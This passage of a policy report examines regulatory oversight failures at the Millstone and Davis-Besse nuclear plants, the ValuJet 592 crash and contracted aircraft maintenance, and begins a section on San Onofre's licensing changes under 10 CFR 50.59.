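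GAO found that the watch list was failing as an early warning. NRC managers first discussed Millstone at their June 1991 meeting and discussed it again at all but one of their later meetings, but they did not list it until January 1996. The NRC listed Salem, in New Jersey, only after its owner had shut it down over safety problems. It never listed Cooper, in Nebraska, although that plant too had shut down. The NRC had no precise criteria for listing a plant, and consultants at Arthur Andersen found ten unlisted plants with indicators similar to those of listed plants.

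GAO traced some of the delay to the NRC's patience with the companies. Millstone's managers kept announcing reorganizations and improvement plans, and the NRC would wait a year or two to see whether each one worked. In the early 1990s, the agency had also stopped assessing management in its inspections. Both the industry and the NRC regarded competent management as the company's business, and NRC officials doubted they had the skills to judge it. GAO wanted the assessments to be mandatory.

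The NRC accepted the main point of this criticism but denied that it had left unsafe plants running. It argued that the reactors had enough backup systems to stay safe despite their faults, and a senior official said that Unit 2 had been operating safely before it shut down. If so, the reactors' design was making up for poor management. This defense is less convincing because the NRC did not know what condition the reactors were in.

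### The Reactor Oversight Process

In April 2000 the NRC replaced the watch list and the plant ratings behind it with the Reactor Oversight Process, which still governs operating reactors. King (2026) writes in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* that the old ratings were widely seen as inconsistent, highly subjective and opaque.

The new process divides a plant's performance into seven "cornerstones":

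- preventing events that could lead to an accident
- keeping safety systems ready
- keeping the barriers around the fuel intact
- preparing for emergencies
- protecting workers from radiation
- protecting the public from radiation
- guarding the plant against sabotage

The NRC assigns colors to inspectors' findings and the company's performance data, from green for very low significance through white and yellow to red. A published table, the action matrix, then sets the agency's response, which ranges from routine inspection to keeping the plant shut. A plant's decline should therefore bring a stronger response without a vote by senior managers. In August 2026, for example, the NRC (2026) reported two green findings at the Palisades plant in Michigan and issued no formal citation for the violations involved.

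Management is not one of the cornerstones. Inspectors can note that a finding reflects a wider weakness, such as poor problem-solving, but the regulator mostly infers the quality of a company from the condition of its plant. This makes the process more objective than the watch list, but probably slower to reveal that managers are beginning to fail.

The NRC is now cutting back its inspections. On March 25, 2026, the commissioners approved changes that, with earlier cuts and others planned for security, reduce routine inspection hours by 38 percent, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). A typical two-reactor site previously received about 2,012 hours a year, and it will keep its two resident inspectors. A separate vote in April cut the resources for security inspections by about half. The commissioners also shrank the team inspection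 that checks whether companies fix their own problems, and failing to do this was Millstone's central failure. The team inspection will take place every three years, with two fewer inspectors and a narrower scope (Herrera, *Staff Requirements*, 2026).

The case for the cuts is based on 25 years of data. King reports that the yearly number of events that could have led to core damage fell by about 60 percent between 2000 and 2024, and that sudden reactor shutdowns are at about half their early rate. Findings worse than green fell by about 70 percent, although the NRC attributes some of that to changed thresholds for security findings. The first two trends are good evidence that the average plant has become safer, since they don't depend on how hard inspectors look.

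The industry's averages are weaker evidence about the worst plant, since they were improving in the 1990s too, while Millstone declined. The commissioners have ordered a review, due in December 2028, of the combined changes, and have allowed the staff to adjust inspections again if safety performance falls significantly.

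## Davis-Besse: penalties for a company and its engineers

In March 2002, less than two years after the NRC adopted the Reactor Oversight Process, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor. A valve had stuck open at the same plant in 1977, in the incident that foreshadowed Three Mile Island. A few months before the discovery, the plant's owner, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, had persuaded the NRC to let the reactor keep running, partly with false information. The NRC kept the plant shut for two years, much as it had at Millstone. This time the government also pursued individual employees, including engineers, whose jobs required no license.

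### How acid ate through the lid

The lid, which engineers call the reactor vessel head, was a steel cap 18 feet across and 6 inches thick. Sixty-nine vertical tubes, or nozzles, passed through it, most of them for the control rods that regulate the chain reaction. The nozzles were made of a nickel alloy that was prone to cracking. The water inside the reactor contained boric acid, which also helps control the reaction.

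Water that escapes through such a crack usually flashes to steam and leaves dry boric acid crystals, which do no harm. If some of the water stays liquid, though, evaporation concentrates the acid, which then corrodes carbon steel. In tests that the reactor maker Westinghouse reported in 1987, the steel lost about 0.4 inches a month.

At Davis-Besse the acid leaked through nozzle 3, near the top of the lid, and the corrosion went undetected for at least four years. Workers found it while repairing the nozzle, which tipped against its neighbor. Solid steel would have held it in place. They cleared away the boric acid and saw that the carbon steel beside the nozzle was gone. Only the stainless steel lining remained, about three-eighths of an inch thick, according to the NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014). GAO, which in 2004 investigated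 the NRC's role, put the lining at less than a third of an inch and reported a slight bulge and signs of cracking.

The designers did not design the lining to hold back the reactor's pressure. If it had burst, the cooling water would have escaped, and if the emergency systems had then failed too, the core would probably have melted. In 2004 the NRC preliminarily estimated that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

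### The signs that inspectors missed

The leak had left traces throughout the containment building. FirstEnergy cleaned boric acid out of the air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, and came to treat the job as routine maintenance. Filters on the radiation monitors normally lasted a month, but they clogged hundreds of times and collected rust particles. NRC inspectors noted the problem in 1999 and called it a "distraction to plant personnel".

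The plant was also losing water that nobody could account for. The loss rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8 in 1998, mostly because of a leaking relief valve. After FirstEnergy repaired the valve in 1999, the loss was still 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute. NRC inspectors didn't pursue the increase over the original rate because the limit was 1 gallon a minute. FirstEnergy later calculated that the leak beside the hole had been about 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of that limit.

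The best chance to find the damage came during the refueling shutdown in spring 2000. Workers could reach the lid only through openings of 5 by 7 inches, because FirstEnergy had spent more than a decade putting off a modification that would have improved access, mainly to save money. They left significant deposits on the lid because they ran out of time under the restart schedule, and someone recorded that the lid was clean. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown one of the NRC's inspectors at the site photographs of the rust-colored acid. The inspector didn't remember them, but told GAO that he wouldn't have thought them significant.

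The NRC regarded FirstEnergy as a good performer, so it sent fewer inspectors and asked fewer questions. Under the new oversight process, Davis-Besse received only green ratings until the workers found the hole. The NRC also received fewer complaints from people at the plant, with 10 allegations between 1997 and 2001 compared with an average of 31 at other plants. Complaints had helped to expose Millstone, but having few of them did not mean that Davis-Besse was safe.

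### The shutdown order that the NRC drafted

In spring 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around nozzles rather than along them. Such a crack can break a nozzle off, and the pressure in the reactor would then shoot it out of the lid. In August the NRC asked the owners of the twelve reactors most at risk to inspect their nozzles by December 31, which meant shutting the reactors down, or explain why they could safely wait. The owners of ten gave the NRC plans to meet the deadline, and the owner of D.C. Cook Unit 2 in Michigan agreed to mid-January. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its next refueling, at the end of March.

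The NRC had good reason to suspect a leak. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked, leaking nozzles, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. The plant's operating limits forbade any leak through the reactor vessel. But NRC officials decided they needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown on those grounds, and they could get that proof only by shutting the reactor down.

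The staff drafted an order on a different ground, that the plant might be in a hazardous condition. The agency had no guidance for such orders, so they borrowed five principles it uses to judge license amendments. In mid-September they concluded that Davis-Besse met only one, compliance with the existing inspection rules, and they later doubted that it met even that one.

At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners, and asked what the company could offer to avoid it. The next day FirstEnergy proposed to shut down by February 16, to run the reactor 7°F cooler until then, and to name an operator who would start emergency cooling if a nozzle blew out. One NRC official thought these measures were "window dressing". Others valued the last measure, but later learned that the operator would have other duties. The NRC accepted the offer within days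 but took a year to send the company its written reasons.

The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had let Davis-Besse keep running largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC denied this, and GAO found no records that would settle the matter.

That autumn, FirstEnergy had argued in letters to the NRC that its past inspections were good enough. In 2005 the NRC found that the company had willfully given incomplete and inaccurate answers, and said it would have shut the plant immediately if it had known about the leak. The NRC may have overstated how much the letters misled it. NRC staff thought the company's records of its 1998 and 2000 inspections were so poor that they ignored both inspections when calculating the risk. But the letters did help hide how much acid was still on the lid, the best clue that the plant had a worse problem than cracked nozzles.

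### The NRC's risk estimate

The decision to allow seven more weeks rested partly on a calculation that three professors of nuclear engineering later checked for GAO. NRC staff put the chance that a nozzle would break off at 1 in 50 per year. They multiplied this by FirstEnergy's figure for the chance that such a break would damage the core, 1 in 370, and got about 1 in 18,500 per year. They counted seven weeks as a tenth of a year, which gave roughly 1 in 200,000 for the period of the delay.

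That was too high by the NRC's own guidance. The agency would generally reject a license change that raised the yearly risk of core damage by more than 1 in 100,000, and this increase was over five times as large. For a temporary relaxation of a plant's operating limits, the suggested ceiling was 1 in 2 million, a tenth of the estimate. NRC officials replied that the risk would last only seven weeks and that they had allowed much higher risks at other plants.

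The true risk was probably higher still. The calculation covered only nozzles that broke off, so it left out the corrosion of the lid. GAO's consultants thought the NRC should have anticipated corrosion, given the published tests and the experience of French plants. The staff also calculated no margin of error, and the consultants believed that a proper one would have been wide enough to make the estimate of doubtful value. One NRC official told GAO that he had disregarded the estimate, while others had largely relied on it.

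GAO did not call the decision itself wrong, given how little the NRC knew at the time. It recommended specific guidance on when to shut down a plant. The NRC disagreed because it thought its existing rules covered most situations and its senior managers could judge the rest.

### What the company paid

Days after the discovery, the NRC set conditions for restarting the reactor, and in April 2002 it created a special panel to oversee the plant. FirstEnergy had to replace the lid and correct the programs that should have caught the corrosion. It bought a lid from a canceled plant in Midland, Michigan, and replaced the managers at Davis-Besse. The plant's safety culture, meaning how much weight its staff and managers gave to safety, was one of the last issues resolved. In a survey in November 2003, about 17 percent of workers still thought management cared more about cost and schedule than about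 safety and quality.

The NRC approved the restart on March 8, 2004. Its *Approval to Restart the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2004) came with an order for five years of annual outside assessments of operations, engineering, problem-solving and safety culture. The agency continued extra inspections through 2009.

The shutdown cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, compared with about $60 million for a routine refueling. In April 2005 the NRC proposed a penalty of only $5.45 million, including $5 million for running the reactor with a leak from May 2000 to February 2002. The legal maximum for that violation was about $75 million, but the agency took into account what the shutdown had already cost. For the false answers in 2001 it proposed $120,000, the most the law allowed for a single violation on a single day.

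The Justice Department could go further. In January 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million, including $4.3 million for community projects, and prosecutors deferred the criminal case against it. According to EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* (2006), the company could not pass the cost on to its customers. FirstEnergy also admitted that the government could prove the company's employees had knowingly made false statements on its behalf.

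### Barring people who hold no license

Engineers usually hold no license that the NRC could take away, and until 1991 the agency could issue orders only to license holders. A utility could dismiss a dishonest employee, or the NRC could make it do so, but that person could then find work at another plant without the agency or the new employer knowing.

The NRC closed this gap with the deliberate misconduct rule, which covers employees of utilities and of their contractors and suppliers, whether or not they hold a license. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Deliberate misconduct* forbids them to knowingly cause a utility to break the NRC's requirements, or to submit information they know is false or incomplete in a way that matters to the agency. The NRC can bar anyone who does either from nuclear work. Unlike a licensing requirement, the rule lets people work without the regulator's permission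 until the regulator forbids it.

After Davis-Besse, the NRC ordered five-year bans for four people, and prosecutors brought charges against some of the same people and two others.

| Person | Five-year NRC ban | Criminal case |
|---|---|---|
| David Geisen, manager | Ordered in January 2006; a licensing board set it aside in 2009 | Convicted on three counts |
| Andrew Siemaszko, engineer | Agreed to it in June 2009 | Convicted on three counts in a separate trial |
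| Dale Miller and Steven Moffitt | Ordered; both settled with the NRC in 2006 | Not charged |
| Rodney Cook, contractor | No | Acquitted |
| Prasoon Goyal, design engineer | No | Deferred prosecution |

Nobody went to prison. Geisen's sentence included four months of home confinement and three years of probation, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008). Siemaszko got three years of probation and a $4,500 fine.

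A criminal court convicted Geisen, but the NRC's licensing board, a panel of judges within the agency, cleared him. The judge at his trial told the jurors that they could convict him if he knew his statements were false or had deliberately avoided finding out, and they convicted him without saying which. The misconduct rule covers only people who know, so the board could not rely on the verdict. It heard the evidence itself and decided that the NRC's staff had not proved that he knew, even under a much easier standard than the criminal court's proof beyond a reasonable doubt. His ban had taken effect at once, so more than three and a half of its five years had passed before the board ruled in his favor. In 2011 the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order (Denying Application for Attorneys’ Fees)* also denied his request that the government pay his legal costs.

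The NRC's *Deliberate Misconduct Rule and Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness* (2014) proposed extending the deliberate misconduct rule to cover deliberate ignorance. The agency dropped this change a year later because it agreed with commenters that the standard was too subjective to apply easily (*Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders*, 2015). In 1991, it had similarly dropped "careless disregard" from the original rule after commenters warned that the standard would discourage people from working in the industry.

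### Fifty-one recommendations to the NRC itself

In September 2002, an NRC task force reported on the agency's own failures. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* records that it made 51 recommendations and that senior managers endorsed all but two. One of the rejected proposals was to review how utilities weigh cost when deciding on inspections and repairs. The agency had carried out the other 49 by January 2006, according to the *NRC Statement on Justice Department Davis-Besse Action* (2006).

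Many of the changes concerned what inspectors look for and how they hear about problems at other plants. The NRC trained inspectors to recognize boric acid corrosion and set up a central office to collect and share reports of incidents. It also required utilities to examine the surface of the lid and to test the nozzles for cracks before they leak. In 2010 these tests found flaws in 24 nozzles of Davis-Besse's replacement lid, before acid had weakened the steel. The NRC had FirstEnergy replace the lid again in 2011.

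The task force proposed no method for judging a utility's safety culture. GAO asked for one, much as it had asked for management assessments after Millstone. The NRC again objected, although regulators in Canada, Finland and Britain were already assessing safety culture. The NRC later strengthened the Reactor Oversight Process's checks for a weak safety culture.

### A deterrent, or blame passed down?

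The argument for prosecuting individuals starts from the NRC's dependence on what utilities tell it. David Uhlmann, who led the Justice Department's environmental crimes section, told reporters that "it does not pay to lie to the NRC". A $120,000 fine on a company gives an engineer little personal reason to refuse to sign a misleading letter. An engineer who could get a criminal record has more reason to refuse, and can explain that risk to a manager who asks for a signature.

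However, managers made most of the decisions that let the hole grow. They postponed the modification, limited the time for cleaning and tolerated leaking equipment. The NRC blamed a lack of management oversight for much of the damage. Yet the company paid to avoid a trial, and the people who stood trial were a manager, an engineer and a contractor. EHS Today described Siemaszko as the "whistleblower" in the case.

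If the aim was to punish whoever caused the corrosion, the blame fell on people who were too junior. But the charges concerned what people told the NRC in late 2001, and a manager's bad decisions in earlier years don't excuse a false statement to a regulator. The prosecutions are harder to defend as a deterrent. One defendant was acquitted, and one tribunal convicted another defendant while a different tribunal found in his favor, so an engineer at another plant could not have drawn a clear lesson.

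The threat of prosecution also deters only people who know, or strongly suspect, that a statement is false. At Davis-Besse the plant's records wrongly described the lid as clean, and an honest engineer could have copied that error into a letter. Because the NRC's rule requires actual knowledge, it may give people a reason not to check. The NRC can, however, cite the utility for inaccurate information whether or not anyone lied.

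## ValuJet 592: mechanics, repair stations and contracted maintenance

On May 11, 1996, a DC-9 flown by the low-fare airline ValuJet caught fire minutes after leaving Miami and crashed into the Everglades, killing all 110 people aboard. The fire began in a cargo hold, among boxes of old oxygen generators that the repair company SabreTech had removed from other ValuJet aircraft. SabreTech mechanics had signed off on a safety step that nobody had carried out.

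The engineers who handled Davis-Besse's inspection records needed no license, but aircraft maintenance has licenses at every level. The FAA had certified ValuJet, SabreTech and many of the mechanics who did the work.

### Who may repair an airliner

An FAA mechanic certificate carries an airframe rating, a powerplant rating (for engines and propellers), or both. A mechanic with both is known as an "A&P". Other people can also work on aircraft, under tighter limits.

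| Worker | How the worker qualifies | What the worker may do |
|---|---|---|
| Certificated mechanic | FAA written, oral and practical tests, after an approved school or 18 months' experience (30 months for both ratings) | Do, supervise and approve most work under the rating, for any employer |
| Repairman | An employer's recommendation, plus training or 18 months' experience in a specific job | Do or supervise that job, for that employer only |
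| Uncertificated worker | The employer's own judgment | Do work that a certificated person supervises, but not approve it |

In 1996 a repair station needed certificates only for the people directly in charge of its maintenance. It could judge everyone else by practical tests or employment records. The NTSB's accident report, *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997), shows that only 252 of the 587 people who logged hours on three ValuJet aircraft at SabreTech in Miami, or 43 percent, held a mechanic certificate. Of the 587, 145 were SabreTech employees, and about 66 percent of them held the certificate. The other 442 were temporary workers, of whom 36 percent held it. They came from outside labor companies, which were also responsible for checking their qualifications.

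### From the cabin ceiling to the cargo hold

An oxygen generator is a steel cylinder about 9 inches long that supplies oxygen to the passengers' masks if the cabin loses pressure. Pulling a mask tugs a cord, which removes a pin and lets a spring-loaded hammer strike a small explosive charge. The charge starts a chemical reaction that releases oxygen and typically heats the outside of the cylinder to 450 to 500°F. A safety cap over the firing mechanism prevents this from happening by accident.

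In early 1996 ValuJet bought three used MD-80 airliners and sent them to SabreTech for overhaul. Most of the oxygen generators in two of them had passed their 12-year service life, so ValuJet asked SabreTech to replace the full set in both. From mid-March, workers removed about 144 generators, of which roughly 138 could still fire.

ValuJet's instruction card for the job had seven steps. The second was to cap any generator that was still live. The card left out an eighth step in the manufacturer's manual, which covered storage and disposal and referred to instructions for firing old generators safely before throwing them away. Alaska Airlines' card for the same job included those instructions.

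SabreTech had no caps, because its Miami shop had never done this job. Its contract apparently made ValuJet responsible for supplying unusual parts. One mechanic said he had overheard a colleague talking to a supervisor about the need for caps. The colleague said the supervisor had told him the company had none, but the supervisor denied that anyone had raised the issue. The mechanics considered taking the caps from the new generators, but those caps had to stay on until a final test of the masks. Instead, they taped the cords around the cylinders or cut the cords off.

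SabreTech's mechanics were working 12-hour shifts, seven days a week, and the company owed ValuJet $2,500 for each day an aircraft was late. Seventy-two people worked on the oxygen generators, and outgoing shifts did not consistently brief incoming ones.

Two mechanics each signed the card for one aircraft. The first knew that the generators needed caps but did not check whether anyone had fitted them. The second said that his lead mechanic had told him to "go out there and sell this job", which he took as an instruction to sign. An inspector who knew about the missing caps also signed the paperwork for one aircraft, after someone assured him that the parts department would take care of it. Both mechanics told investigators that they had been thinking only about whether the MD-80s were fit to fly. The MD-80s had new generators by then, and the danger came from the old ones, which were in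 five cardboard boxes.

Most of the old generators had green tags, meaning "repairable", when they should have had red tags, meaning scrap. A mechanic left three of the boxes in the shipping area without telling anyone what they contained. In early May a potential customer was due to inspect the premises, and SabreTech's director of logistics told his staff to clear the floor. A stock clerk offered to prepare the boxes for ValuJet's base in Atlanta and believed the director had agreed. The clerk had no training in sending hazardous goods by air. He assumed the green tags meant the canisters were empty, added bubble wrap, and labeled the boxes "aircraft parts". A colleague wrote on the shipping ticket that the canisters were empty.

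ValuJet was not authorized to carry hazardous cargo, and its ramp workers were trained to recognize it, but the boxes had no hazard warnings on them. One worker heard a clink as they stacked the boxes around spare tires in the forward hold of Flight 592.

The hold was class D, which had neither a smoke detector nor an extinguisher. It had a fire-resistant lining and little airflow, so that a fire inside would use up the oxygen and die down, but this fire produced its own oxygen. The cockpit recorder picked up an unexplained sound just over six and a half minutes after air traffic control cleared the aircraft for takeoff. People were shouting "fire" about 20 seconds later, and the aircraft hit the ground less than four minutes after the sound.

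### Three causes in two layers

The NTSB named three probable causes:

1. SabreTech failed to prepare, package and identify the generators properly.
2. ValuJet failed to oversee its contracted maintenance.
3. The FAA failed to require smoke detection and fire suppression in class D holds.

The first two are failures of organizations, and the third left a weakness in the aircraft. The NTSB named no individual in any of the three, although it was "alarmed" by the willingness of mechanics and inspectors to sign for work they knew was incomplete. It judged that caps would very likely have kept the generators from firing.

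This seems to have been mainly a company failure. A mechanic certificate covers a person's ability to make an aircraft safe, and the mechanics did fit working generators to the MD-80s. The clerk whose label helped put the old generators on another aircraft didn't need a certificate for that job. Hiring more certificated mechanics might not have prevented the crash, because several people at SabreTech already knew about the caps. The better argument for personal certificates is that people who could lose them should be less willing to sign for work they haven't done. At SabreTech, deadlines and reassurances from supervisors outweighed that risk.

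ValuJet had contracts with 21 maintenance companies, three of which did its heavy maintenance, the long overhauls that take an aircraft out of service. It posted three representatives at SabreTech to watch the work on the MD-80s. Two of the representatives were contractors, and the agreement barred all three from supervising SabreTech's workers. One said that he had seen generators without caps, warned mechanics that they were dangerous, and asked several times for someone to move the box. He did not follow up on the missing caps. ValuJet had audited SabreTech in February 1996 and listed faults in areas such as storage and scrapped parts, but SabreTech had not replied in writing by the time of the crash.

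The FAA was paying a lot of attention to ValuJet itself. It made 1,471 maintenance-related inspections of the airline between October 1993 and the crash. In February 1996 it began a 120-day special inspection and stopped the airline from adding aircraft or destinations. That same month, an analysis at FAA headquarters recommended considering whether to recertify ValuJet, but the local office that oversaw the airline did not receive the analysis until after the crash.

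None of the 306 inspections in the special program's first ten weeks took place at a heavy maintenance contractor. The FAA's maintenance inspector for ValuJet had tried to inspect SabreTech in January, but left after a few hours to deal with another problem. A different inspector was responsible for SabreTech and visited every week or so, but he also oversaw 30 other certificate holders. Neither inspector was properly checking the work that SabreTech did for ValuJet.

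Fire protection in the cargo hold would not have depended on anyone at SabreTech. The NTSB had asked the FAA to require it in 1988, after a leaking chemical started a fire in the class D hold of an American Airlines jet, which landed safely. The FAA refused in August 1993. It estimated the cost at more than $350 million, which it considered too high for the benefit, and argued that the equipment would do little against the extreme fires that illegally shipped oxidizers cause. The FAA knew of five fires that oxygen generators had started in transit since 1986, one of which destroyed a DC-10 on the ground in Chicago.

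The NTSB accepted that a suppression system might not have put out the fire on Flight 592, but concluded that it would have slowed the fire, and that with an early alarm the pilots would probably have had time to land. Nobody could test this conclusion, but it is more convincing than the FAA's earlier argument because the pilots needed only enough time to get back to Miami. The fire may also have started before takeoff, in which case an alarm could have kept the aircraft on the ground.

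### The grounding and the prosecution

ValuJet kept flying for five weeks after the crash. On June 18, 1996, it agreed to stop and to pay the FAA $2 million toward the cost of investigating the airline. The FAA returned its certificate on August 29, after ValuJet had rewritten its maintenance program, added managers and cut back its use of contractors. The airline resumed service on September 30 under a plan that started with up to nine aircraft, down from 51. SabreTech gave up its Miami repair station certificate in January 1997.

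Federal prosecutors then charged SabreTech and three of its employees. According to AccessWDUN's *Repair company's lack of hazmat training fined $500,000* (2002), this was the first prosecution of an aviation company over an American air disaster. The jury acquitted SabreTech of conspiracy, false statements and willfully breaking the rules on shipping hazardous materials. It convicted the company on eight counts of recklessly causing the shipment and one of willfully failing to train its staff. Two of the employees were acquitted of every charge, and the third fled before the trial. The judge ordered SabreTech to pay a $2 million fine and about $9.1 million in restitution.

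An appeals court threw out the eight counts of recklessness in October 2001. Dubina (2001) explained in the court's opinion, *United States of America versus SabreTech, Inc*, that recklessness was a crime only under aviation law, and the government had issued its hazardous materials rules under a separate law that punished only willful violations. Officials added an aviation law to the legal basis for some of those rules in December 1996, seven months after the crash. Dubina also wrote that the repair station's staff had made mistakes but "did not commit crimes".

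SabreTech's conviction for failing to train staff survived, and in August 2002 a judge fined the company, by then defunct, $500,000. Florida had also charged it with murder and manslaughter, but according to FreightWaves the state agreed to drop those charges.

As at Davis-Besse, much depended on what the law required prosecutors to prove about a defendant's state of mind. But the only conviction that stood here was for a failure by the company. That fits the NTSB's account of what went wrong better than convicting one mechanic would have.

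### New rules for cargo holds and contractors

Within two weeks of the crash, the government temporarily banned oxygen generators as cargo on passenger aircraft, and it made the ban permanent that December. The ban depended on people recognizing what they were shipping, and the NTSB reported that generators had since been carried on a Continental Airlines passenger flight. In February 1998 the FAA issued the rule on class D holds that it had rejected five years earlier. The rule gave airlines until March 2001 to install smoke detection and fire suppression.

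The FAA also required airlines to list their main maintenance contractors in the documents that define what each airline may do. An airline had to audit a new contractor before using it and keep checking its work afterward. FAA inspectors also had to visit these contractors, but officials told the NTSB that one visit to each would be enough. The NTSB wanted the FAA to watch contractors' maintenance work as closely as the airlines' own.

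That did not happen quickly. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2003 that large airlines had spent 47 percent of their maintenance budgets on outside companies in 2002, up from 37 percent in 1996. At one airline, contractors accounted for about 44 percent of maintenance costs, yet in a year FAA inspectors had inspected the airline's own maintenance 400 times and repair stations only seven times. The auditors found faults at 18 of the 21 stations they visited. In 2008 the inspector general reported that nine large airlines were sending out 71 percent of their heavy maintenance checks, about double the share in 2003, and that the FAA still lacked full data on where the work was going.

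### Repair stations abroad

Much of the work has gone overseas. The FAA's *Drug and Alcohol Testing of Certificated Repair Station Employees* (2024) estimates that its new testing rule will affect about 977 repair stations in 65 countries. These stations hold the same kind of FAA certificate as American ones, but their supervisors and the people who approve their finished work have needed only suitable training or experience. In the United States, people in those roles must hold a mechanic or repairman certificate.

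The Transport Workers Union (TWU) argues that such exemptions give airlines a reason to move jobs out of the country. It has an obvious interest in keeping the jobs, though the difference in the rules is real. Congress addressed it in section 302 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024. As TWU's *FAA must act to implement critical safety standards* summarizes it, the law has four parts:

- Foreign supervisors must hold an FAA mechanic or repairman certificate.
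- Foreign maintenance workers must pass background checks.
- The FAA must inspect foreign stations without warning.
- The FAA must collect data on where airlines send aircraft and what work the stations do.

The FAA missed a November 2025 deadline for the rule on supervisors' certificates. In January 2026, TWU's *Letter to Administrator Bedford on Implementation of Foreign Repair Station Safety Requirements* (2026) complained that the agency had finished only one of the tasks Congress had set.

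The repair industry has tried to soften some of the requirements. The law calls for an unannounced inspection of each station every year, and ARSA (2024) suggested telling stations which months to expect inspectors, so that key staff would be there. That would avoid wasted trips but also give a careless station time to tidy up. SabreTech's staff cleared the shipping area, including the generators, because they were expecting a visitor.

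The FAA has made some progress on reporting. In August 2026 it told airlines what they must report each year about heavy maintenance done abroad. According to ARSA's *Maintaining Simplicity in Newly Required Part 121 Reports*, the reports must include where the work was done, what it was, when it was completed, and safety-related defects that the airline identifies in the aircraft.

The drug and alcohol testing rule for foreign repair stations took even longer. Congress first asked for it in 2012. In 2016 it gave the FAA 90 days to publish a proposal, which appeared in December 2023. The final rule followed a year later, and stations have until December 20, 2027 to comply. A country can ask the FAA to accept its own testing program instead. The FAA estimates that if every country did so, the applications would cost about $117,000 in total, compared with $56 million over five years if every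 station had to run an American-style program.

In a statement published with the rule (FAA, 2024), Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, called it important because few countries test maintenance workers. An Aviation Week opinion article, *Foreign Repair Stations Must Prep For FAA Substance Testing*, objected that there was "no evidence of risk" to justify it. The ValuJet case gives the rule little support, because the NTSB did not identify drugs or alcohol among the causes. The requirement for certificated supervisors is more relevant to what happened in Miami, although SabreTech already had certificated people in charge.

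### Does contracting out cause accidents?

A second crash, in January 2003, looks like strong evidence that it does. An Air Midwest commuter aircraft crashed on takeoff at Charlotte, North Carolina, killing all 21 people aboard. Two days earlier, a contract mechanic in West Virginia had adjusted the cables that control the aircraft's pitch and left them with too little travel. He had never done the job on that type of aircraft, and the inspector who checked his work was also training him. The NTSB again criticized the airline and the FAA for poor oversight. It also found that the aircraft was loaded too heavily toward the tail.

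But airlines that do their own maintenance can fail in similar ways. In January 2000 an Alaska Airlines MD-83 crashed off California, killing 88 people, after a screw that moved part of its tail wore out for lack of grease. The airline's own mechanics were responsible for greasing the screw, and the FAA had let the airline grease it less often.

Two or three crashes can't show whether contracting out maintenance makes airlines less safe, and comparing airlines is difficult. An airline that contracts out most of its maintenance may also be new, growing fast, short of money or flying different aircraft, and any of these could affect its safety. Fatal airline crashes in the United States became rarer as contracting grew, which makes a large harmful effect unlikely, but improvements in aircraft and pilot training could still hide a smaller one.

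There is much better evidence that contracting out weakens oversight, because the NTSB and the inspector general both found that FAA inspectors focused on the airline's own premises while maintenance was going to outside contractors. The annual reports under the 2024 law could help show whether contracting out affects safety, because they will link where an aircraft was overhauled to the defects the airline reports. But they cover only work done abroad, so researchers would need matching records from American repair stations and airlines' own hangars to make a fair comparison.

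## San Onofre: changing a reactor after it is licensed

In 2010 and 2011, Southern California Edison restarted the two reactors at its San Onofre nuclear plant, near San Clemente, with new steam generators that Mitsubishi Heavy Industries had designed and built. One of the generators leaked within a year, and neither reactor ran after January 2012. The leak harmed nobody. But Edison had installed the generators mostly without asking the NRC to approve them first, and critics argued that the agency should have insisted on a full review.

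A reactor's license covers a particular design, and San Onofre is a test case for who decides when that design has changed enough to need new approval.

### Which changes need the NRC's approval

Utilities replace parts and rewrite procedures throughout a reactor's life. They judge each change against the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and analyzes the accidents it must withstand. Under 10 CFR 50.59, a rule dating from 1962, the utility itself decides whether a change needs the NRC's approval.

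The utility first screens the change, to see whether it affects how the plant performs its safety functions or the analysis behind them. If it does, the utility compares the change with eight criteria. According to eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the utility needs a license amendment if the change would do any of these things:

1. make an accident in the safety report more than minimally more frequent
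2. make important safety equipment more than minimally more likely to malfunction
3. make the consequences of an accident more than minimally worse
4. make the consequences of a malfunction more than minimally worse
5. make a new type of accident possible
6. make it possible for safety equipment to malfunction with a new result
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
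8. depart from a method of calculation that the safety report describes

A utility also needs an amendment to change its technical specifications, the operating limits written into the license. It can make other changes without an amendment, but it must keep a written justification and send the NRC a summary at least every two years.

Few changes get as far as the eight criteria. *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2014) reports about 475 screenings and five full evaluations for one reactor in a typical year, and a national total of about 49,000. The NRC could hardly approve that many changes one by one. Its inspectors instead check a sample at each plant every three years. A regulator of frequently updated AI models would have similar difficulty approving every update.

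When a plant's operator asks to amend its license, the NRC publishes the request, and people whose interests it affects can ask for a hearing. A hearing can take many months, but the NRC can grant the amendment before the hearing ends if it finds that the change involves "no significant hazards consideration". To meet that standard, the change must not significantly raise the probability or consequences of an accident, make a new kind of accident possible, or significantly reduce a margin of safety. Congress gave the NRC this power in 1983, after a court ruled that the agency should have offered a hearing before allowing radioactive gas to be released from the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island.

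### The new steam generators

In a steam generator, hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of narrow tubes and boils a separate supply of water around them. The steam drives the turbine. The tube walls keep the radioactive water out of the steam, so a leaking tube can release radioactivity outside the containment building.

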